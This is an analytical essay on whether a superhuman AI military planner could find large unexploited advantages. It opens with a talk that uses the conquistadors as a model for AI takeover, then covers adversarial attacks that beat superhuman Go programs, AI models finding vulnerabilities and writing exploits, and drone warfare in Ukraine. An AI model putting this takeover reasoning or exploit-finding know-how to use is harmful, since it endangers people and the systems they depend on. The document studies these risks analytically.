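In the early sixteenth century, small European forces defeated much larger states within a few years. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire and Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca empire. In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses these conquests to argue that a conqueror doesn't need overwhelming technology or more strength than everyone else combined.

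The Europeans had better weapons, but their guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. Based on equipment alone, Kokotajlo would have expected them to beat a force perhaps ten times their size, but the empires they defeated were about ten thousand times their size. He argues that they could do this because conquest is largely diplomacy. A conqueror can start small, win a battle, gain allies and use them in the next one.

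Cortés's local allies also weaken the comparison. By Kokotajlo's own figure, 98% of Cortés's army was native. In the discussion after the talk, one participant cited the historian Matthew Restall, whose *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* stresses that local peoples were looking for allies against each other. On this view, the Spanish joined an existing conflict and ended up in charge. They also left many local rulers in place at first, so they took over the top of the empire much sooner than they controlled all of it.

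Disease is the other common objection. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, the year before it fell. An epidemic had probably also killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro's invasion, leaving two of his sons to fight a civil war. Disease can't explain the Portuguese victories in the Indian Ocean, but Portugal had heavily armed ocean-going ships there.

The sources may also exaggerate the conquerors' skill. In *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal, Gardiner notes that Spanish accounts presented the conquest as a just war and the native people as childlike. Kokotajlo also mentions perhaps six to twelve other expeditions that wandered the Americas, found little and starved.

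These cases still support the narrower claim that a modest advantage can have an enormous effect when the defender doesn't understand what kind of contest it is in. In 1532 the Inca ruler Atahualpa agreed to meet Pizarro, who took him prisoner. Atahualpa had a huge army nearby, but he had no experience of Spaniards and apparently did not expect so few men to try to capture him.

### What AI found in Go

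The board game Go is a much better measure of slack, because every move is recorded. Professionals had studied the game for centuries and had strong reasons to exploit each other's mistakes. Then, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a later program, KataGo, to rate more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players. The quality of play changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Players were doing more than memorising the program's answers, since their moves also improved when they differed from its choice, and on moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position not found in earlier recorded games.

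*Computers and chess masters*, a review of such research, reports a gain of about two percentage points in under two years. AI is the likely cause, because in a natural experiment the review describes, Korean players doing army service had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

The size of the remaining gap is even more relevant to strategic slack. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) rated nearly a million moves by how far they fell short of a program's choice. The average shortfall was 3.43 points for winners and 3.88 for losers, so the difference between the two groups was about an eighth of either group's shortfall. Two rivals can be evenly matched while both fall far short of the best possible play, because competition mainly removes the mistakes that a rival can spot.

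Even superhuman play left room for improvement. In 2017 a version of AlphaGo beat the world's top Go player, Ke Jie, 3–0. A few months later a new version beat the earlier one by 89 games to 11, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

However, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves. This is consistent with the other results, because Beheim concentrated on the first two moves, while Shin and colleagues looked at the first 60. Over centuries of play, people may have found good first moves without finding the best way to continue.

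People may also be unable to use everything a machine discovers. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly fights in different parts of the board depend on each other. Professionals now accept stronger dependence between fights than they did before 2016, although the trend began around 2008. But in close games, their error rate rises with the number of fights, while Go programs' error rates stay low. By analogy, a campaign plan that depends on dozens of linked decisions might work well only if machines make most of them.

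### Results that mathematicians overlooked

In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had shaped research on hard computing problems for 27 years. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Checking every combination of values for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis held that, for some constant c greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

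OpenAI posted its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) with a computer-checked proof. Lance Fortnow reports in a blog post, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), that two researchers soon posted simpler proofs. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) described another simplification. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of the company's models had independently found the core of a similar method with no human input, producing 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) in the process.

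The simpler proofs suggest that people could have found the answer. People sometimes miss an answer because they are looking in the wrong direction. After an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought belief in the conjecture had held people back. She thought the experts who later studied the AI's answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. Another mathematician, Andrew Sutherland, told the magazine that a problem's reputation for difficulty can keep people away from it.

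Armed forces also hold shared assumptions, such as the French view before 1940 that the Ardennes would slow any major attack. A planner that doesn't share them might quickly find an unexploited advantage.

But mathematics is an imperfect guide to war, most obviously because in war an enemy responds. A surprise attack, unlike a theorem, loses much of its value once the enemy has seen it. There is also no way to verify a campaign plan as reliably as software can check every step of a proof. And a failed offensive may destroy an army, whereas a search through mathematics can fail on many problems without harm.

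Even a correct discovery may have little practical use. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that OpenAI's new method will never beat the standard software for the problems it solves. The method takes time of about 2 to the power of c × n × log log n / √(log n), where n is the number of variables and c is an unstated constant. With a million variables, base-2 logarithms and c = 1, the exponent is about 0.97n, hardly better than the n needed to check every combination. A planner might similarly find a better way to fight that makes almost no difference with the forces a country has.

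### Why there may be little to find

Weisiger (2025), a political scientist, makes the best case in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that a superhuman planner would find little unexploited advantage. Weisiger argues that capable opponents in war quickly learn to be unpredictable, like a defender who decides by tossing a coin. Even a perfect planner would often lose to such opponents. The German attack on France in 1940 was a gamble that could have ended with the attackers surrounded. A superhuman planner might have picked the best gamble available, but it would still have risked defeat.

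Real armies are probably more predictable than this argument assumes. They train to a common doctrine, depend on particular roads and ports, and have commanders with known habits. But an enemy needs enough evidence to recognise a habit. It needs about ten observations to tell a defender who guards the plain 90% of the time from one who tosses a coin. If the defender guards it 60% of the time, the enemy needs roughly 200 and gains only 6 points by finding out. Two armies may never fight 200 comparable battles, whereas a poker program can collect that many observations in minutes.

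A small advantage also matters more when there are more decisions. If the better side has a 55% chance of winning each of three independent engagements, it has a 57% chance of winning most of them. With 101 engagements, that chance rises to about 84%. In Go, small advantages can accumulate over a couple of hundred moves. A war decided by two or three large operations depends more on luck, although one with thousands of small drone fights might be closer to Go.

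Weisiger's second argument is that modern firepower can destroy any large force that gathers in one place, so an attacker will take heavy losses breaking a well-prepared defence, however clever the plan. A superhuman planner might find the way through with the fewest losses, but the attacker would still lose soldiers and equipment.

Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that the main change on the battlefield since 1900 is that weapons have become deadlier and reach farther. Armies survive by using what Biddle calls the *modern system*. Soldiers spread out, use cover and concealment, and move in small groups while others fire to suppress the enemy. Infantry, armour and artillery protect each other. On a larger scale, armies defend in depth and hold reserves. The system took shape by 1918, partly through German infiltration tactics.

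Biddle's theory can support either side. If the best response to modern firepower has been public for a century, a planner may have little to add for an army that has mastered it. But according to *Transformation*, Ashbrook's review of the book, Biddle considers force employment, the way an army uses what it has, the key to success or failure in battle. The publisher, Princeton University Press, adds that new technology can have opposite effects depending on how an army fights. Using the same forces better can therefore matter a great deal against an army that has not mastered that response. But the weaker army may already know what to do and lack the training to do it, which a better planner would not fix.

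Limits on prediction also reduce what a planner can gain. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially until a forecast is useless. Suppose a planner's picture of a battle is wrong by 1%, the error doubles every day, and the plan fails when the error reaches 100%. The plan then lasts log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 days. Data a hundred times more accurate would extend that only to 13.3 days.

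Nobody has measured how quickly such errors grow in war. Some outcomes are easy to predict, such as the defeat of an army that runs out of fuel, and a planner can update its plan as reports arrive. Chaos is therefore a stronger argument against a detailed month-long plan than against a machine that makes good decisions every hour.

### Blind spots in superhuman programs

Weisiger also warns that a military AI could have weaknesses that an enemy could find. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes such weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. An opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo won more than 97% of its games against it, even though amateurs could beat that opponent. Its main trick is to let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring and capture it. Human experts learned to use this trick without a computer's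 help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- *Practising against known attacks*: KataGo's developer added positions of this kind to its training, and it stopped losing to the original attacker. After further training that took 8% as much computing power as the defence, the attacker won 92% of its games. Another attacker won 56% against a later version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.
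- *Repeated rounds of attack and defence*: after nine rounds, the program beat nearly all the earlier attackers. A new one, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, won 81% of games. But it won only 4% when the program searched eight times as much per move.
- *A different type of neural network*: the new program reached roughly the level of top human players, but lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

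The defences therefore made attacks harder and more resource-intensive without removing the vulnerability. The results also show that a system can be strong on average yet highly exploitable. A force that relied on a superhuman planner might win most battles and still lose badly to a weaker enemy that used one unusual tactic.

The attackers could practise as much as they liked against a copy of the program that was not learning, which a wartime enemy might not be able to do. An enemy could do so if it stole the software, or could learn something similar by fighting thousands of drones that all run the same version. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known, unchanging attack took few resources, so frequent updates would help if the force noticed the problem in time.

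### Where the slack is likely to be

The argument that a superhuman planner would find little unexploited advantage is strongest when two capable armies have prepared defences, similar weapons and years of watching each other. Weisiger accepts that the advantage is much larger when one side is unprepared for modern battle, as Iraq was against the United States. Even in Iraq, battlefield success did not let the United States establish the government it wanted.

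A superhuman planner may also find a lot of unexploited advantage when the contest is new to both sides. Armies have had a century to learn to use cover against artillery, but they have only a few years of experience with large numbers of small drones. Network defenders may have had little time to find the weaknesses in newly written software.

Superhuman Go programs are a reason to doubt that capable rivals will have found nearly every advantage, even in an old contest. A Go professional may play thousands of games with clear results, while a general might command in one or two wars, so commanders are probably further from best play than Go professionals were. But luck and firepower also affect who wins a war, so each improvement in a commander's decisions may help less. A superhuman planner would probably gain something useful against a prepared peer, but gains on the scale of the conquistadors'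 seem likely only against an opponent that badly misunderstands the threat.

### How to measure it

An armed force could estimate an army's exploitability with the method used to attack KataGo. It would write the army's doctrine into a simulated defender, hold that defender fixed and train an attacker against it. The attacker's gain over the value of the game, which is the result if both sides played optimally, would be a lower bound on the simulated doctrine's exploitability, since a better attacker might find more. Where nobody can calculate that value, the force could compare the attacker's results with those of the best human attackers. Some of the gain would come from errors in the simulator, so the force would need to try the winning attacks in the field.

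A direct test would run live exercises with identical units and give AI help to some commanders, chosen at random. The opposing side would have to be free to do its best. If AI raised the share of wins from 50% to 75%, about 55 battles in each group would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a rise to 60% would take nearly 400 in each group. An army could run that many battles with platoons or companies but not with corps, so a small unexploited advantage at the campaign level may be impossible to measure in peacetime.

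The same opponents should play again after studying their defeats. In the example with the plain and the hills, the new armoured attack was worth 10 points against an unprepared defender and 5 against one that had adjusted. A trial that stopped after the first battle would count all 10 points as slack, while rematches could show how much of the gain lasts.

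## Cyber operations as a measurable test

Cyber operations provide some of the best data on how quickly people turn a capability into an attack. Hackers start exploiting hundreds of software flaws every year, and security companies record when the attacks begin. An army can't fight hundreds of trial campaigns to collect similar data.

Most of the work also happens in software. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner doesn't allow, and an *exploit* is code that takes advantage of it. Finding the vulnerability corresponds to search, and getting an exploit to work corresponds to validation. Attackers can often install the target's software on their own machines and test an exploit there, so the simulation-to-reality gap is much smaller than for a battle. Fielding mostly means copying files. Adoption can also be quick because criminal gangs don't have to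 convince a military hierarchy, although a military unit still needs permission to attack. If AI can remove most of the exploitation lag anywhere, it should probably do so first in cyber operations.

### How long attackers take to use a published flaw

Most publicly known vulnerabilities have an entry in an international list called CVE ("Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures"). The security company VulnCheck compares the date of each entry with the earliest evidence that someone attacked the flaw. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median gap fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

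This doesn't necessarily mean attackers got faster. The percentages below come from counts in the longer version, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

| Time from publication to first evidence of attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 26% | 32% |
| 1–2 years | 10% | 11% |
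| More than 2 years | 26% | 19% |

Attackers used 38% of the flaws within 31 days in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The median fell because old flaws made up less of the total. Without flaws more than two years old, the median would have risen slightly, from at most 31 days to at least 32. New flaws had also become more plentiful, with CVE entries growing by 45% in half a year, while flaws newly known to be under attack grew by only 10%.

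Other datasets give very different figures, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant (Google) | Mean time from patch to first attack | 63 days (2018), 5 days (2023) | −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck | Median time from CVE entry to first evidence of attack | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
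| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to listing in a US government catalogue of attacked flaws | 8.5 days (2024) | 5 days (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock | Mean time from disclosure to exploit | 2.3 years (2018) | 1.6 days (2026) |

Mandiant's average is negative because it includes *zero-days*, flaws that attackers use before a patch exists. A few very early attacks can make the average negative, so it doesn't by itself show that attacks routinely begin before the patch, which is how Kutscher (2026) interprets it in *M-Trends 2026*. For example, if attackers used nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean would be (9 × 3 − 97)/10 = −7 days. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* provides better evidence. It reports that 97 of the 138 attacked flaws Mandiant studied from 2023 were zero-days. But the number of zero-days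 has not risen sharply since then. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 in 2025, within its recent range of 60 to 100 a year.

Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 serious new flaws under attack in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Its figure is much lower than VulnCheck's, perhaps because it concentrates on these flaws.

The steepest fall comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website with many well-known supporters. In a blog post, Jericho (2026) objects that the site defines what it measures in two different ways and that hardly anyone tracked attacks systematically in 2018. The site also relies on CVE dates, which can be years later than the real disclosure. Jericho works on a rival database, but these are serious problems. Even simple counts differ widely, with 320 zero-days for 2024 on the website and 89 in Jericho's database.

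Attackers have probably become faster since 2018, though nobody can say by how much. Most of the change came before AI was good at writing exploits. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) credits AI with cutting attack times from months to hours, but Kutscher, whose company investigates break-ins, does not think the breaches of 2025 were a direct result of AI.

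Better organisation sometimes saved more time than better technology. In 2022, criminals who had broken into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand access to a second gang. By 2025 the median handover time was 22 seconds, because the first gang had begun installing the second gang's tools in advance.

### What AI changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find vulnerabilities and write exploits with little human help. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that it did both for every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

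Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic released a modestly stronger successor, Mythos 5, in June.

Epoch AI found the gain in discovering flaws harder to judge. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level. But spending on the search had also surged, with Anthropic offering up to $100 million in free use of its models, so older models might have found many of the same flaws given the same spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data that had already been heavily checked, including by other AI tools.

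The tests also do not show how well the model would perform against an alert opponent. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a large improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Quinn, the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Testing an exploit on a copy of the target's software can show whether it works, but not how quickly the target's security staff will notice it.

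By the middle of the year, better AI had affected the number of known flaws much more than the number of attacks. Epoch AI (2026) found that the number of serious flaws published in June was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the announcement. Garrity looked at 1,061 flaws found with AI's help and saw evidence of attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. We can learn little from this comparison about what attackers can do with AI, because it leaves out any flaws that they found and kept secret.

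Attackers are using AI too. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have stopped the attack in time. Recorded Future (2026) found that AI mostly helped attackers with existing methods in the first half of 2026. Most attackers had no access to Mythos Preview then, so the data are weak evidence about what will happen once similar models are common.

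### The HAWK signature scheme

HAWK was a proposed method for producing digital signatures, which prove that a message is genuine. Its designers, including researchers at Leiden University (2026), meant it to withstand attacks from future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Mythos Preview had found, in 60 hours of work, an improved attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* puts the cost at about $100,000.

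Halving the key strength reduces the work of breaking a scheme by far more than half. Going from 128 bits of strength to 64 cuts the number of steps from about 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

Two years is about 290 times as long as 60 hours, but that ratio doesn't measure how much faster AI did the work, because the reviewers had other schemes to examine and other jobs, and the 60 hours count only the search that succeeded. Still, none of the experts had found the attack, though it was there for any of them to find.

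HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). They could act so quickly because the evidence was mathematical and nobody was using HAWK yet. If banks and governments had already installed it, the designers could have admitted the problem just as fast, but replacing it might have taken years.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

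In the first month or so of Project Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that progress on security used to be limited by how quickly vulnerabilities could be found, and is now limited by how quickly people can check, report and patch them.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Security firms checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious. They confirmed that 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects, which had patched 75. Patches took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

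In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports a total of 26,153 findings after nearly five months. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. Even at the rate implied by the higher figure, fixing the rest would take about 25 years. Many of the findings are minor or mistaken, so the real backlog is smaller. The security writer Schneier complains that Anthropic has released too little detail for outsiders to check its claims.

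Patching went much faster when organisations fixed their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of an Anthropic tool that finds flaws and proposes fixes used it with the less powerful Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. AI can therefore speed up patch writing considerably if the code's owners are ready to accept the patches.

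A patch protects only the computers that have it. CyberScoop reports that in Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations, the median time to install a patch fully rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38%. Since they never fully fixed most of these flaws, the 43-day median probably understates the typical delay. Cyentia, a security data company, warns that such averages are hard to calculate and are usually only estimates.

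Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, which draws on more than a billion records from 10,000 organisations, also finds that patching has got slower. Qualys sells patching tools, so it benefits from alarm about slow patching, but its finding agrees with Verizon's. Companies often delay a patch because they have to test it with their other software, or because installing it means shutting down a machine they need.

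If a patch takes 14 days to write and another 43 to install, using AI to cut the writing to one day would reduce the total from 57 days to 44, or by less than a quarter. US government guidance now recommends installing the most urgent patches within three days, which for most organisations would save much more time than writing them faster.

### From a break-in to a military result

Time-to-exploit data cover only the period before an attack begins, but the exploitation lag lasts until a capability is used decisively. The war in Ukraine suggests that a very long time can pass between the start of an attack and decisive use.

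In December 2015, Russian hackers cut power to roughly 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and engineers restored it within about six hours. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that hackers usually have to choose between speed, strong effects and control over what happens. Maschmeyer says this attack took well over a year to prepare. AI might make such preparation much faster, but it can't stop engineers from switching the power back on by hand.

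On the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which Ukraine's forces used. Those forces used other means of communication and kept fighting. In December 2023, an attack on Ukraine's largest mobile phone company left millions of people without service for days, with no obvious effect on the front. Jon Bateman's *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that cyberattacks may have helped Russia modestly at the start of the invasion but did negligible damage after that. Russian missiles and drones have done far more lasting damage to the power grid than cyberattacks have.

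Ukraine is only one case, and it was unusually well prepared. It had faced Russian hackers since 2014 and had help from Western governments and technology companies. None of these attacks used AI as capable as the models of 2026, which could help attackers hit many more targets at once. But even a "splendid first cyber strike", a single attack that disabled a rival's forces, would have to keep them disabled long enough for the attacker to benefit.

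Spying is different because spies can benefit from secret access without damaging anything. Kutscher reports a median of 122 days between break-in and discovery in espionage cases, compared with 14 days for all cases. Staying hidden for four months is usually worth more to a spy than breaking in a week sooner.

### What carries over to physical forces

Faster search can create a queue at the later stages, and this is the lesson from cyber operations that transfers best. Anthropic's model found tens of thousands of possible flaws, and people fixed a few hundred. Operational concepts would probably wait longer to be tested, because a field exercise costs far more than checking a bug report. Ownership should matter much as it does in cyber operations, so an air force that controls its drones' software could change their tactics sooner than an alliance whose members all have to agree.

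Physical offensives are harder to test in advance than cyberattacks, because an attacker can copy a mail server but not an enemy army. A failed offensive also does the attacker far more harm than a failed break-in, after which the attacker can try another target the same day. Commanders will therefore want much stronger evidence before acting, so the intervals for software are closer to a lower limit for physical forces than to a forecast. Defenders may be slower too, since countering a new kind of physical attack may require new equipment rather than a software patch.

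Drone fleets are somewhere in between, because only their tactics can arrive as software. An armed force can order its units to install an update, which should make it faster than the companies in Verizon's study. But if its drones are flying missions from a dozen bases, it will have to choose, like a company with a busy server, between taking machines out of use now and running the old version for a few more weeks.

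## Whether rivals would copy and counter just as fast

If a country used AI to find a new way of fighting, its advantage would last only from the first use of that method until a rival effectively copied or countered it. If the rival also has strong AI, this *advantage window* may shrink along with the leader's own delays.

### What a rival can do

A rival can respond to a new concept in three ways:

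- *Copying the concept* means fighting the same way. The rival has to work out what it has seen, get similar equipment and retrain its forces. It also needs the money and the capacity to reorganise that Horowitz emphasises.
- *Countering the concept* means making it stop working. The rival has to understand why the concept works but may not need similar equipment. Moving fuel depots away from the front can counter short-range drones, for example.
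- *Copying the AI* means getting a planner about as good as the leader's. This doesn't stop an attack by itself, but it helps the rival find answers to this attack and to later ones. The rival needs a capable model, enough chips to run it, a good simulator and data on its own forces.

Before the first attack, the rival might find clues in large exercises, unusual purchases, new manuals or troop movements. Afterwards it has wreckage, video and recorded radio signals. Some concepts are easy to recognise from this evidence, such as a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which leaves the cable on the ground. A planning system that only improves the timing of ordinary attacks leaves no comparable evidence, and the defender might blame its defeats on bad luck.

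People also tend to miss what they don't expect. In *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare*, Gray (2006) describes Thomas Mahnken's finding that American intelligence analysts between the world wars were most likely to notice a foreign innovation if it fitted their expectations, had already appeared in battle or interested the American services too. An AI-made concept that human officers had dismissed would probably meet none of these conditions before its first use.

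A countermeasure can also reveal the weakness it fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which a freely available model, GLM 5.3, used security fixes for Firefox to build working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000.

### Comparing the time to win with the time to respond

D is the time from a concept's first use to a decisive result, and W is the advantage window. The advantage is decisive if D is shorter than W. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

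| Who has strong AI | D (months) | W (months) | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 12 | 24 | Yes |
| Only the leader | 6 | 24 | Yes |
| Both, and the rival's whole response is ten times faster | 6 | 2.4 | No |
| Both, but the rival still has to build equipment | 6 | 13.2 | Yes |

When only the leader has strong AI, better planning halves the time the leader needs to win. That time doesn't fall further because the leader still has to move its forces and produce ammunition. When both sides have strong AI, the rival counters after 2.4 months, long before the leader can win.

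But a tenfold fall in W assumes that AI speeds up everything the rival has to do. Suppose the original 24 months consisted of 3 to understand the attack, 9 to find an answer and 12 to build equipment and train people. If AI makes only the first two steps ten times faster, W is 0.3 + 0.9 + 12 = 13.2 months, and the advantage is decisive again. With D at 6 months, the rival would have to finish building and training within 4.8 months to respond in time. Whether AI helps the attacker or the defender more therefore depends largely on which has more physical work to do.

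The rival may also get strong AI later than the leader. If it can't begin its 2.4-month response until it has caught up, the leader needs to be more than 3.6 months ahead when it attacks (6 − 2.4). This slightly underestimates the rival, which could start looking for an answer with weaker AI.

### How quickly Ukraine and Russia answer each other

The war in Ukraine provides the best current evidence on W, since both sides adapt while fighting and observers have dated many of the changes. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) describes a phase of the war defined more by technological competition than by territorial gains.

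Much of this competition concerns the radio link between a drone and its operator. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews, reports that in 2023 small attack drones mostly used two frequencies, 868 and 915 megahertz. As jamming spread, operators moved to other frequencies, which by 2025 ranged from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Neither side had enough jammers to cover that entire range along the whole front.

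Fibre-optic control avoids jamming because the drone unrolls a thin cable as it flies and sends no radio signal. On 7 March 2024 the Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov reported that Russian drones were using it. Ukrainians had copied the method a week later.

That week is a misleading measure of how fast an army can copy something. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that it had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, but that 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. At that price, the cable for a 20-kilometre flight would have cost $40,000. Production of the fibre grew from nothing only in 2024–25. According to The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025), Russia had overtaken Ukraine in some areas by September 2025, as its widespread use of fibre-optic drones showed.

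Finding a good countermeasure to fibre-optic drones has taken longer than copying them. Soldiers shoot at them with shotguns, and their cables snag on trees, which forces pilots to fly slowly through woods. But the drones remained in heavy use more than two years after the first reports of them. Their typical range was 15–25 kilometres in January 2026, and later reports mention 40–50 kilometres.

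Interceptor drones took longer still to develop. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) says Russia's Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones arrived in August 2022. Ukraine could shoot them down with missiles, but a missile can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, while a Shahed costs about $35,000. In February 2024, 18 months after the Shaheds arrived, a Ukrainian unit first used a small drone to bring down a fixed-wing one. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in 2025, at $1,000 to $5,000 each. On 24 March 2026, it made the first confirmed interceptions with remotely operated drones, whose pilots can sit far from the front. According to ThePrint, Ukraine's defence ministry claimed that interceptors stopped 33,000 drones of various types that month.

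Russia had begun to respond well before then. From late 2024 it added jammers and cameras with machine vision to some of its drones. By September 2025 it was mass-producing reconnaissance drones that detect an approaching interceptor's radio signals and dodge automatically.

Estimates of the typical cycle vary because they measure different things. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, says analysts put the cycle of measure and countermeasure at a few weeks. It says Russian forces adapted to the cold in the winter of 2025–26 and gained a brief advantage along the front, until the Ukrainians adapted too.

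| Source | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The Strategist | Time before a new technology needs replacing | 7 months (2022), 5–6 months (2023), 3–4 months (2024), 4–6 weeks (early 2025) |
| Molloy | Time to make a major change to a long-range drone | 4–6 weeks |
| CEPA | Cycle of measure and countermeasure | A few weeks |
| Defense.info | Time for Russia to follow a Ukrainian innovation | 3–6 months |

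A technical change probably takes four to six weeks, and an enemy's broader response several months. The Strategist gives no source for its figures, although Molloy's interviews support the recent ones. Most of these changes were smaller than a new operational concept. An army can defeat a particular radio link in weeks, but neither side has found an answer to cheap attack drones in general since 2022.

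A country can also know how to counter a weapon but not have enough defences to stop every attack. Ukraine stopped 92% of Shaheds in May 2026. At that rate, about 64 would get through in a raid of 805, the number of drones and decoys Russia launched on 7 September 2025. Russia has the same problem. Its defence ministry claimed to have shot down 9,418 Ukrainian drones in May 2026, but Molloy reports that strikes since January had put nearly 40% of the country's main oil refining capacity out of action.

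Bureaucracy can slow the response even in wartime. A Ukrainian volunteer group invented a mobile repair workshop for drones in early 2023, then waited nine months for certification, even though it had written the criteria itself. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who used to chair Ukraine's AI committee, told The Strategist that the side able to produce more has the real advantage. AI could help more with designing a better interceptor than with producing it in large numbers.

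### Whether short advantages add up

A series of short windows might be enough for the leader. If it introduced a new concept every two months and the rival needed 2.4 months to answer each one, the rival would always face at least one attack it couldn't yet stop. Defense.info argues that Russia's slower response repeatedly gave Ukraine opportunities of this kind. Its example is Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged between 13 and 41 strategic aircraft.

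The two sides have taken turns holding the advantage, however. In 2025 Russia adapted its drones to attack supply routes behind the Ukrainian front, and the Institute for the Study of War thinks this probably helped its forces advance. In spring 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, large numbers of precise drone strikes helped Ukraine reverse Russia's momentum. These temporary advantages mattered, but none had been decisive after more than four years of full-scale war. For most of them, W was a few months at most, while D was evidently much longer.

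RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) studies a similar question about economic competition between countries with advanced AI. In its simulations, there were two main patterns: either the technology spreads and the leader's advantage fades, or the leader's gains produce further gains until even a modest early lead grows into dominance. War can have similar feedback, because an army that loses aircraft or factories is less able to respond to the next attack. But each new way of fighting also requires some retraining, so a force that changed its methods every two months might confuse its own soldiers as well as the enemy.

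### How far behind a rival's AI would be

*Open-weight* models are models that anyone can download and run. A rival government can use them without permission from the companies that made them, so its AI can be at least as good as the best of them.

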